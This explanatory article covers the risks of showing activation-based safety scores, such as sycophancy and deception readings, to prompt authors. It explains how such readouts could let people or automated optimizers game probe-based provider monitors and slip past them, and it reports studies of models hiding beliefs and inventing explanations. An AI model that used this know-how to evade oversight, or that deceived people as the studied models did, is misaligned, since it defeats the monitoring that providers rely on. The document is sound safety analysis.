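# Risks of making internal safety signals visible to the people writing prompts

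## What are internal safety signals, and who would see them?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes its replies in small pieces and does a very large calculation before each one. Users see the text but not the intermediate numbers in these calculations, which contain a good deal of information about how the model is likely to behave next. Researchers can turn some of these numbers into scores, called internal safety signals, for traits such as toxicity, deception or sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too much, usually by being less truthful).

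So far, mostly researchers and AI companies have looked at such scores. A group at the MIT Media Lab has begun showing them live to members of the public, including people writing a chatbot's instructions. In an interview, MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), the group's leader, Pat Pataranutaporn, compares the result to "a brain scan for AI". Someone who learns that her instructions will produce a chatbot that flatters its users can change them before anybody talks to it. But she may also change them in a way that lowers the score without reducing the flattery. If the company that runs the model uses the same score to catch dangerous use, she has then also found a way to avoid detection, perhaps without knowing that the company uses the score this way.

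### From a prompt to a score

A prompt is the text a model works from. It can be a single question, but most chatbots also have a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation begins. These instructions set its role, its tone and what it should avoid. A prompt author is anyone who writes either kind of text. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes operators, who build products on the model and typically write the system prompt, from users, who chat with it, and notes that one person can be both.

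An author building a chatbot for emotional support might start with a system prompt that tells the model to be warm and always take the user's side. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) gave eighty volunteers a similar task, because a support chatbot has to be kind without flattering the user. They warn that an instruction as innocent as "be supportive" may produce a chatbot that never challenges a harmful idea.

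As a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text at each of its layers (the successive stages of the calculation). Just as three numbers can mark a point in a room, a list of several thousand marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. To find how that point moves when the model becomes sycophantic, researchers instruct the model to be sycophantic and average its activations, do the same with an instruction to be honest, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is called a trait direction. A one-line formula then scores any new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

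A probe does a similar job using a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that takes activations as input and returns a score. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard version, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) on the activations of a single layer.

When software shows somebody the score for one trait, on one prompt or one turn of a conversation, that score is a reading, and the interface that presents it is a display. The provider, the company that runs the model, can also use the score without anyone looking at it. For example, the score can feed a monitor, a system with which the provider flags or blocks harmful use. A monitor that relies on a probe needs a threshold, the score above which it acts. Lowering the threshold gets in the way of more innocent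 people, but raising it increases the false negative rate, the share of harmful cases that the monitor misses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team gave most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic when setting the threshold. Attackers' requests closely resemble those of people defending their own systems.

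### One score, three uses

The support chatbot's author sees the score, shown as a bar for sycophancy, while she is still designing the chatbot. Nobody has talked to it yet, and she can change it with a few minutes of typing. If the score is wrong, she wastes those minutes or, worse, is falsely reassured.

A display can also warn the end user, who usually did not write the system prompt and wants to know whether the chatbot's character has shifted during the conversation. Anthropic simulated thousands of conversations with three open models and found that therapy-style chats steadily pulled them away from their usual helpful character, while coding chats did not. It also released a public demonstration that lets people watch the relevant activations as they type. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*,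 placed a display of six traits beside a chat window and updated it after every message. They point out that if the display indicates low toxicity while the model behaves toxically, transparency becomes "actively misleading". They add that a provider could lower the displayed sycophancy to make a product look safer than it is.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older, related display from 2024 by Yida Chen and colleagues. It used probes to show users what the chatbot's activations implied about the users themselves, such as their age, gender and education, and let them alter those inferences.

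A safety signal can also serve as an alarm for the provider to act on. Anthropic runs a probe over all of Claude's traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, and Google has added probes to Gemini to detect cyberattack requests. Probes are appealing largely because they cost little to run. The model already computes the activations they read, so the only extra expense is the probe itself. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of theirs at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having another language model read every prompt.

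These uses carry very different risks, and the danger is greatest when the score shown to prompt authors also triggers the alarm. Every revision that lowers the score then moves the prompt further from the alarm threshold, and the author can see how far it has moved. If the display and the monitor use separate signals, an author who lowers her score without changing the behaviour misleads herself, and perhaps her users, but the monitor works as well as before. The MIT displays ran on small models in user studies with no alarm attached, so they didn't carry this risk. A commercial provider, though, would have some incentive to use the same probe for both, since after paying for one good probe it has little reason to build a second, worse one for display. The alternative is a held-out monitor, whose scores no prompt author ever sees.

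### Who would be reading it

The support-chatbot author is one of a great many hobbyists. Character.AI, a platform for companion chatbots, has reported more than 20 million monthly users, who had made more than 2.7 million chatbots by 2023. Hobbyists like her have no training in the subject and don't want to deceive anyone. They also tend to guess wrong about what their prompts will do. Volunteers in Karny and colleagues' 2025 study expected their own prompts to score lower for sycophancy than they did.

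A business developer has more at stake. Under Anthropic's rules, operators accept responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms, though they often do not monitor conversations as they happen. A firm might require a sycophancy reading below some threshold before launch, and a developer facing a deadline might adjust the prompt to lower the reading without making the model less sycophantic.

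The reading is useful in a different way to a person with harmful aims, who wants to get dangerous output from the model without triggering the monitor. Without a display, he learns at most whether the system stopped him, but a display also shows him by how much he missed, which is far more useful to anyone making repeated attempts. Probes have trouble catching such people even when the scores are hidden, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

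The last reader is an automated prompt optimizer, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, checks its score and keeps the changes that improve it, perhaps thousands of times. Its target would be the safety reading, which it would optimize regardless of what the number measures or how strange the prompt becomes. Defenders already use this technique. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system for automated search, both to design better probes and to look for prompts that get past them, with early success at each. A developer can also start an optimizer without meaning any harm, by asking an AI agent to "get the safety scores down".

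Any of them might game the signal, which means changing a prompt so that the reading improves but the behaviour it stands for does not. Gaming can be careless, as when the hobbyist rewrites her prompt until the bar looks healthy and believes she has repaired the chatbot. It is deliberate when the author knows that the behaviour remains and wants it to. The distinction matters for blame and for how a provider should respond, since better advice on the screen may help a careless author but will not stop a determined one. It matters less for the signal's reliability, because Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it, applies whatever their intentions. A provider looking through its records might see a run of small edits and a falling score in both cases.

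### What other kinds of openness give away

Some developers publish their models' weights, the fixed parameters that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weights models and inspect their activations directly. The MIT group had to use open-weights models because its method needs activations, which the companies behind closed models do not release. For an open-weights model, a live display shows skilled people little that they could not work out themselves, but it saves them work and makes the information available to people without the skill. For a closed model, the display would show users information about the model's internals that they previously could not see.

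A score from a classifier that reads only text gives a prompt author no information about the inside of the model, because she can already see what her chatbot writes and have any classifier grade it. The model's activations can hold more information than its text. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three supposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A text-only classifier told them apart 57.8 per cent of the time, whereas the activations separated them perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. A better text classifier might have narrowed that gap. Reading text also has its own strengths, and in Google's tests the best results came from using a probe for the clear cases and a language model to read the doubtful ones. But unlike a grade for a reply, a reading from activations is available before the model has written a word, so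 an author or an optimizer can try out one prompt after another without waiting for replies.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products let users read it. This reasoning is more generated text rather than a view of the model's internals, and it can leave things out. In one experiment in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), models made up explanations for their answers and did not mention reasoning that the experimenters had inserted. Their activations lined up with a sycophancy direction, with correlations of up to 0.56, compared with 0.44 for a direction labelled "evil" and 0.41 for dishonesty. These moderate correlations don't amount to a lie detector, but they mean that activations may carry some information that the written reasoning omits.

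### Why the support chatbot's reading fell

Suppose the display shows a sycophancy score of 0.7 for the support chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 1. The author deletes "whatever happens" from the prompt, and the score drops to 0.6. She adds a sentence about honesty, which lowers it to 0.4. She then rewords the opening twice and is satisfied when the score reaches 0.2.

One explanation is that the new wording changed how the chatbot behaves. When a user says he is cutting off his whole family because they do not understand him, it now responds with sympathy and a careful question, where the first version would have encouraged him. The other explanation is that the chatbot still encourages him, and the new wording changed only the activations that the display measures. It could also be something in between.

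The second explanation is plausible partly because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with a user's false claim (that 18 − 12 is 5, for example), agreement with a true claim, and excessive praise. Each had its own direction in the activations, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken one with little effect on the others. If the display tracks only agreement, the author may well have stopped her chatbot from agreeing with false claims while it still flatters every user.

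The difference between facts and opinions is closer to her problem, since people in distress mostly say things that can't be checked in a reference book. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained a probe on cases where a model gave in to a user's factual error, then tested it on cases where the model gave up a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. On a scale where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is chance, the probe's score fell from 0.91 to 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 0.98 to 0.91 for Gemma-3-12B-IT. So a reading of 0.2 might deserve some trust on one model and very little on another, and the author cannot tell which from the bar on her screen. She would have to test her chatbot on the case of the man with the family quarrel and read its response.

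## How is a live readout calculated from a prompt?

Most of the calculation behind the support chatbot's sycophancy bar happens before the prompt's author types anything. The display's developers first have to find a direction for the trait, choose a layer of the model to read, and decide what counts as a high score. Each new prompt then needs only some quick arithmetic, so the bar can update between edits.

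### Building the direction

In 2025 Karny and colleagues had the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 write five pairs of contrasting system prompts for each trait. For empathy, one prompt called for "compassion and genuine care", while its opposite called for detachment and for treating the person's feelings as irrelevant. Haiku also wrote 40 questions about situations that should bring out the trait, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weights model from Meta, then answered every question under every prompt, and the team saved the activations for all 400 replies per trait.

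A model told to be cold doesn't always comply, so the team had a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate how strongly each reply showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They kept replies to the positive prompts only if they scored above 50, and replies to the negative prompts only if they scored below 50. To get the trait direction, v, they averaged the activations over all the tokens (pieces of text) in each reply, averaged the results over the replies on each side, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one.

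Runjin Chen and colleagues published the method in 2025 under the name "persona vectors". According to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the original version sampled ten replies for each pairing of prompt and question, and set half of the questions aside for testing. The MIT group sampled one reply per pairing, which was too few for some traits. When Karny and colleagues moved to the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 2026, their first directions for toxicity and sycophancy worked badly, partly because Llama kept refusing and partly because the judge misread the subtler replies. Sampling five replies per pairing and using a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, solved the problem. So the direction depends a good deal on the judge. The display's "sycophancy" label means whatever Claude's prompts asked for and GPT-4.1 recognised, which may differ from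 what a support chatbot's developer means by the word.

### Scoring a prompt

To score a new prompt, the software runs it through the model and takes the activations, a, at the last token. Karny and colleagues chose this token because it comes immediately before the reply, when the model has processed the whole conversation. The direction comes from replies that the model had already written, but the software applies it to a prompt that the model has not yet answered, so the score is a forecast.

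The 2025 study gives the formula as

s = a·v / ‖v‖

and the 2026 study as

s = a·v / ‖v‖²

Here a·v is the dot product, calculated by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Take v = (2, 0, 1) and a = (1, 3, 2). The dot product is 2×1 + 0×3 + 1×2 = 4. The squared length of v is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, so its length is about 2.24. The first formula gives 4 / 2.24 = 1.79 and the second gives 4 / 5 = 0.8. The largest entry in a, the 3, has no effect on either score because v has a zero in that position. A prompt can therefore change the activations a great deal without moving the bar, as long as the change is in directions the display doesn't measure.

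The two studies calculate the score in similar ways. In 2025 the team divided the score by ‖v‖ a second time to make different traits easier to compare, which again gives 1.79 / 2.24 = 0.8. The 2026 formula does both divisions in one step. In these units, a difference of 1 is the gap between the average positive reply and the average negative one.

Neither formula subtracts a baseline, so zero isn't guaranteed to be neutral. Suppose v came from an average sycophantic reply at (3, 1, 2) and an average honest reply at (1, 1, 1). Under the 2026 formula, the sycophantic average scores 1.6 and the honest average 0.6. The prompt in the example, at 0.8, is much closer to honest than to sycophantic, yet the display puts every positive score on the sycophantic side. In the MIT studies, scores for several traits did fall on both sides of zero, so zero may be closer to neutral for real activations than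 for these invented ones.

### Choosing a layer and a scale

Each layer of the model gives its own direction and score. The team scored a set of test prompts at each layer and kept the layer with the best average fit across all traits. This was layer 20 in the smaller model and layer 11 in the larger one.

The scale also needs a highest and a lowest score. In 2025 these came from 50 prompts per trait, generated to be as extreme as possible in one direction or the other. In 2026 they came from simulated conversations of twelve messages, run in ten different orders, because earlier messages also affect the score. If the highest score is 1.6, the 0.8 from the example appears on the display as 50 per cent. Anything above 1.6 appears as 100 per cent, so an author who lowers an extreme prompt's score from 2.4 to 1.7 sees no change. Negative scores count towards the opposite label, so a rescaled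 score of −0.3 for sycophancy becomes 0.3 for "honest" and 0 for "sycophantic".

A sycophancy reading of 50 per cent means that the author's prompt scored half as high as the most extreme case the developers could produce. The percentage is easy to misread as a probability, but it doesn't measure how many of her chatbot's replies will flatter the user.

### What the validation tested

To check the scores, the 2025 team had Haiku write 25 more system prompts per trait, five at each of five levels of intensity. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in the scores that a straight-line fit to the requested level accounts for. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but only 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement. It was 0.34 for hallucination, which the team attributed to the difficulty of making a model hallucinate on demand.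 In 2026, with ten levels and 100 prompts per trait, R² was at least 0.90 on the larger model for all six traits tested, which included sycophancy and toxicity but not hallucination.

These are good results, but they support a narrower claim than the display implies. The team tested whether the score matches the trait level they had asked a model to write into the prompt. A prompt written to express sycophancy at level 9 presumably asks for it quite openly, so a score could follow that wording closely and still be a poor guide to how the chatbot will treat a distressed user. The human check in 2026 also used the requested levels. Three people read 60 of the prompts and guessed the level of each, and they were off by about one point in ten on average. This confirms that Claude wrote the prompts as requested. To test whether the score predicts the chatbot's behavior, the team would need to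 rate the chatbot's replies and compare those ratings with the scores.

Even for the narrower claim, the R² of 0.90 is probably somewhat high. The team chose the layer with the best fit and appears to report R² on the same prompts it used to choose that layer. Half of the questions in the 2026 validation also came from the set used to produce the directions. R² also doesn't show whether the zero point is in the right place, because a straight line fits equally well wherever it crosses the axis.

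The team also tested the scores in simulated conversations. Claude wrote user messages designed to elicit each trait, and the team measured how far that trait's score moved. With an ordinary assistant persona, messages meant to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, whereas messages meant to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. One message may rarely be enough to make Llama sycophantic, or the score may be slow to register sycophancy.

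A prompt's score also depends on features unrelated to the trait. In the 2025 study, short prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. The team suggested that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but this is puzzling because their formula uses only the last token. They dealt with the problem by restricting the prompts. Volunteers in 2025 had to write at least 100 characters in grammatical sentences, and the 2026 test prompts were all three sentences long. Outside a study, people write prompts of every length. When the support chatbot's author added a sentence about honesty and her score fell from 0.6 to 0.4, part of the drop may have come from the added length.

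### How trained probes differ

Karny and colleagues acknowledge that they chose subtraction for its low cost rather than its accuracy, and that they have not compared it with trained probes. Of the probes that Kramár and colleagues define for monitoring Gemini, the simplest, the mean linear probe, looks familiar:

f = (1/n) Σ w·x

The mean linear probe takes the dot product of each token's activations x with a list of weights w, then averages the results over all n tokens in the prompt. The weights play the same role as v, but training adjusts them until the scores separate attacks from harmless prompts as well as possible. The MIT score also differs in using only one token.

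Averaging works poorly when a harmful request takes up a small part of a long text. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, so that suspicious ones count for more than filler. A rolling-window probe calculates an attention-weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps only the highest.

Suppose ten consecutive suspicious tokens in a prompt score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the attention probe gives each of the ten 20 times the weight of any other token.

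| How the probe combines tokens | Score with 90 ordinary tokens | Score with 10,000 ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.4 | −0.99 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 3.1 | −0.88 |
| Highest ten-token window | 5 | 5 |

If the monitor acts on scores above zero, the mean misses the request in both prompts, attention finds it only in the short one, and the rolling window finds it in both. The methods ranked in the same order in Google's tests with very long prompts, where the mean linear probe missed nearly every attack. With a rolling window, however, one odd passage anywhere in a harmless document can cause a false alarm.

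The software adds a constant to the score, converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and then applies the threshold. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold to minimise a weighted sum of errors on a separate set of prompts, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on innocent questions about cybersecurity. A different provider could use the same probe with other weights and get a much stricter monitor.

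A display that reads the last token and a monitor that searches every ten-token stretch may respond quite differently to the same edit, even when both run on the same model. A provider would have to measure how closely their outputs move together.

### Why deception is harder to label

All these methods need correctly labeled examples. For toxicity this is manageable, since a judge can read a reply and see that it insults the user. Deception is harder to label because a false statement may be a mistake, a joke, a line in a story or a lie, and the words can be identical in all four cases. The essay *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* likewise supports using probes where people can judge the output text, but argues that probes for internal deception only postpone the hard part until someone tries to validate them.

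Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. To label an example, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do. In one case, a user asks Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question and says that the right answer will help him do serious harm. Gemma gives a wrong answer, which looks like deception, but then tells him that it did so to disrupt his plan. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a guard who assures the President that nothing has gone wrong, and it describes the guard's posture and steady gaze. The benchmark that supplied the scenario would count this as dishonest, but the response reads like fiction. A prompt may even change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that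 it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, and they doubt that it was lying.

They leave sycophancy out of their definition because researchers can measure it from behaviour. The support chatbot's author can therefore check a sycophancy reading against actual replies, but she would have much less to check a deception reading against.

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoided the problem by labelling the instruction instead of the reply, a method described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The model received a prompt to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the same factual statement in both cases, and the probe learned to tell which prompt the model had received. The method ignored the last five tokens of each statement so the probe could not simply learn whether the statement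 was true. The probe then did surprisingly well on different material, such as a simulated trader concealing insider dealing, and its developers reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies with 1 per cent false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later found an error in the released code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 per cent.

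More recent work has mostly found fault with the label. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of the two instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5 per cent. On one set of lies told under pressure, probes trained with the original pair of instructions scored 0.374, where 0.5 is chance, and those trained with a pair written for that kind of lie scored 0.697. The researchers advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions could still tell the instructions apart when the replies stated nothing that could be true or false. The probes had learned to recognise the instruction, and they did not rank actual lies consistently.

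In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier detectors on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most did well when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, because the system prompt alone was then enough to tell them apart. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer under the character's prompt, the score of one version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A second test explains much of this drop by showing that the detectors had largely learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. The model had to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the researchers supplied a correct answer in the wrong brackets and a wrong answer in the right ones. Nearly all the detectors rated the wrong answer as more truthful.

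This is a serious weakness in a display for prompt authors, because a system prompt consists of instructions. A chatbot that follows an instruction to always take the user's side might get a reassuring score for honesty. The MIT directions may share the problem. After the judge's filtering, every positive example is a reply in which the model was told to show the trait and did, and every negative example is one in which it was told to do the opposite and did. None shows a model flattering a user after being told to be honest, which is the case the support chatbot's author most needs to catch. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new truth probe on examples that included false answers given under instruction, and it scored at least 0.9 in both versions of the character test on all three models they tried. Adding similar conflicts to the examples used for a sycophancy direction might improve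 it too.

Lies that nobody asked for are even harder to detect. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector scored 0.90 to 1.00 on deception that followed an instruction, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on deception that arose without one. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. The model used feminine forms when it translated her sentences into French, then denied having any idea of her gender. Detectors that rely on activations or on the probabilities of the model's answers had averaged 0.81 to 0.85 at telling lies from honest replies when a prompt told the model to lie, but they scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models, where 0.5 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, though the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

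### Readouts in words

An activation oracle gives its readout as a sentence instead of a score. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. The software puts placeholder symbols into the oracle's prompt and adds the recorded activations at those positions inside the oracle. The oracle then answers a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". The roughly one million training examples included questions about a chatbot's system prompt and exercises in guessing the neighbouring text. In one test, the target model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

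A prompt author could ask an oracle whether her chatbot is about to flatter someone and get a reason along with the answer, but current oracles are not trustworthy enough for this. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and made things up when asked for detail. In one test, a model had changed its answer to please the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from honest reasoning. It did better on tasks close to its training, such as noticing that researchers had artificially altered the activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in four ways and made the oracles more pleasant to use, but they describe the gains in capability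 as marginal. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can also fail to mention particular concepts even when those concepts are present in the activations.

Many of the apparent successes have a simpler explanation, which *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls text inversion. The oracle infers the text that produced the activations and paraphrases it. With the support chatbot, it might well recover the prompt the author had just written and report that the model intends to be warm and supportive.

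## What do people do when they can see the readout?

### The case for a dashboard

The idea of showing users a model's internal state came before any working display. Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, pointed out that cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers, while chatbots show users only text. They suspected that a language model internally represents both the user and itself, including whether it is currently producing fact or fiction, and they wanted to display both representations beside the conversation. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently told someone "You have not been a good user", and they thought a warning light for that kind of hostility might have helped.

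They argued that even a faulty display would be useful. The screen in a Tesla shows the cars around it, and at traffic lights these sometimes flicker and jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the system's picture of the road is imperfect. The driver can also check the screen against the view through the windscreen. The author of a support chatbot sees no such flicker when her sycophancy bar is wrong, and she has nothing to compare the bar with until the chatbot starts talking.

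Viégas and Wattenberg called their argument "tentative and untested" and raised the main objection to it themselves, which is that somebody trying to make a chatbot say something harmful could use the readout to get there faster. They conceded that this may be true, but compared the readout to a speedometer, which tempts some people to find out how fast the car will go but still makes driving safer. They gave the same answer two years later in *Dashboards for AI* (2025), and added that dashboards might lead to agreed limits, as speedometers go with speed limits. The comparison is weakest here, because a prompt author may be able to lower her reading without changing what it is meant to measure, and a limit would give her a reason to. A driver can't normally lower a speedometer reading without slowing the car, and the police measure her speed with their own equipment.

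TalkTuner, a 2024 system by Yida Chen and colleagues at the same laboratory, put half of the proposal into practice by showing users what a chatbot inferred about them. People who tried it reported that the chatbot felt more transparent and was better to use. In *AI Dashboard Design*, a talk from December 2024, Viégas said that it had also changed how they thought about AI and made bias and unreliability visible. These findings concern attitudes, and TalkTuner had an advantage over a sycophancy display because users could tell immediately whether the chatbot was right about them, for example when it took them for teenagers.

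### Eighty people design a support chatbot

Karny and colleagues (2025) tested the other half of the proposal, a display of the model's own traits. They recruited 80 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked each to write a system prompt for a companion chatbot that could offer emotional support in difficult times. Participants predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Then 42 of them pressed a "Check Persona" button and saw a sunburst, a circular chart with a longer wedge for each stronger trait. The other 38 saw only a list of definitions. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could rewrite the prompt at any point, but doing so erased the conversation.

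People wrongly predicted 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyse. They expected their chatbots to score higher than they did for empathy, encouragement, factual accuracy and honesty, and lower for sycophancy. Their largest error was underestimating seriousness, by 1.8 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average, and effect sizes written as d, below, use the same unit.) Some of these errors overlap, because the 15 traits are the two ends of eight scales, with one end left out. Underestimating "sycophantic" and overestimating "honest", for example, are much the same mistake counted twice. Still, people were wrong about at least one end of every scale.

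People were better at predicting whether their chatbot would score relatively high or low on a trait than at predicting the score itself. Their predictions correlated positively with the scores on all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. Much of the error may therefore come from the scale, since the participants had never seen the extreme prompts that set its upper end. Someone who gave her chatbot 8 out of 10 for empathy and got a score of 0.5 may still have understood the chatbot well. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting coarse ratings into scores may have made people look worse calibrated than they are.

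People who had the display liked it, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. They also trusted their chatbots more at the end than those without it, at 5.60 against 5.13 (d = 0.46). The team presents this as a significant effect of the display, but the evidence is weak. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the display made no difference, was 0.042, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. None of the other nine questionnaire comparisons fell below the cut-off, and ten independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about 40 per cent of the time. The display group had also reported slightly more trust before seeing the display, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

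If the trust effect is real, it is a little worrying, because nothing else improved with it. Participants with the display wrote 1.64 prompts on average, compared with 1.58 for those without it. The two groups' final chatbots had similar scores on every trait, and participants with the display were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Pataranutaporn told MIT that the result shows "transparency alone is not enough". The team suggests that the task was too easy, since almost any sensible prompt gives an acceptable support chatbot, and that a single session was too short to learn from the chart. Participants also had little reason to rewrite their prompts, because both groups scored around 6 out of 7 when asked whether they had arrived at the character they wanted.

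Some participants did notice a problem. One wrote "I explicitly asked for truth and honesty", but the chart showed a low score for these, and the chatbot then gave false information. Here the display worked as its designers hoped, because the warning came before the behaviour. Another participant found that changing the prompt altered the character more than expected, and that small adjustments were hard to make.

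The study provides little evidence for or against gaming. Participants wrote an average of 1.64 prompts each, so a typical participant saw one or two charts, and nobody gained anything from a lower score. The "toxic" reading never rose above zero, so there was no toxicity score to lower. Sycophancy did register, but the groups' final scores for it were similar, so there is no sign that people lowered it by any means.

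### A display that follows the conversation

In 2026 Karny and colleagues studied users rather than prompt authors. Each of their 246 participants read one of two prewritten system prompts, for a helpful assistant or for a "bold, independent" role-player, and rated how the chatbot would behave on six traits. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again. Everyone did this first without a display, then again with the other prompt. In the second session, 81 randomly assigned people had no display, 85 had a static sunburst chart calculated from the system prompt alone, and 80 had a live one that changed after every message. The live version also had a panel tracing each trait through the conversation, and it marked the message that caused the biggest change.

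The team converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and compared them with the model's scores:

error = √( (1/6) Σ (rating − score)² )

The sum runs over the six traits. Suppose a participant misses the empathy score by 0.8, one other score by 0.4 and the remaining four by 0.2 each. The squares add up to 0.64 + 0.16 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.96, a sixth of that is 0.16, and the square root is 0.4. Because the misses are squared, the empathy miss accounts for two-thirds of the sum. For the main result, the team used each trait's average score over the whole conversation.

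Without a display, people did badly, with errors of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, and they did slightly worse after ten minutes of conversation. For the assistant, the average error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.64 after it. These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the scores were typically around 0.5 in size, a participant who left every slider at zero would have had an error of about 0.5, which is lower than the average.

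In the second session, people with either display had smaller errors than people with none (d = −0.36), and people with the live display did better than those with the static one (d = −0.32, p = 0.037). Most of the benefit came with the role-player, whose scores varied more. The effects are modest, and the team had not preregistered its predictions. The raw size of the effects is also unclear, because the paper reports an average error of 0.33 with a display, and a drop from above 0.6 to 0.33 would be much larger than a d of −0.36 implies.

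| Comparison in the second session | Effect on error (d) | What participants had in front of them |
|---|---|---|
| Any display against none, before the chat | −0.49 | The chart, beside the rating form |
| Any display against none, after the chat | −0.36 | The static chart or the live one |
| Live against static, after the chat | −0.32 | A chart for each message, against one chart |

People improved by only half a standard deviation, even though the scores were on the same screen as the form they were filling in. The instructions asked them to weigh the chart together with the prompt, so they weren't supposed to copy it, but many evidently gave their own reading of the prompt considerable weight.

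People who never had the display rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale after the study than before it, and their trust in it rose by 0.27, although their accuracy had not improved. Neither display group showed a significant increase. Karny and colleagues conclude that the display tempers overconfidence. That is plausible, but finding a significant rise in one group and not in another does not establish a difference between the groups. The conclusion also fits poorly with the 2025 study, in which people with the display were more trusting than those without it.

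### Graded against the display's own numbers

A bigger problem with the 2026 result is that the team measured accuracy against the same scores that the display shows. Even if the sycophancy direction were faulty and its scores had nothing to do with how the chatbot behaved, the people who saw those scores would still have given ratings closer to them than the people who didn't.

Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not simply have read off the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation and no single chart showed its average. This is a fair answer to the charge of copying, since people with the live display had to watch a dozen or so charts and form an overall impression. But that impression was still of the display. The result shows that people with no training can follow six traits on a chart for ten minutes and remember roughly what they saw. It doesn't show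 whether they understood the chatbot any better, because the team had never checked the scores against anybody's judgement of the replies.

Part of the gain may not come from the particular scores. If people tend to give extreme ratings and the charts mostly show moderate values, a chart for some other chatbot might also have reduced the errors by teaching people how the scale works. Showing one group a mismatched chart would have tested this. The obvious remedy for the larger problem is to have people who never saw the display read the conversations and rate the chatbot, then check which participants' ratings were closer to theirs. The team has published its data, so this might not need a new experiment.

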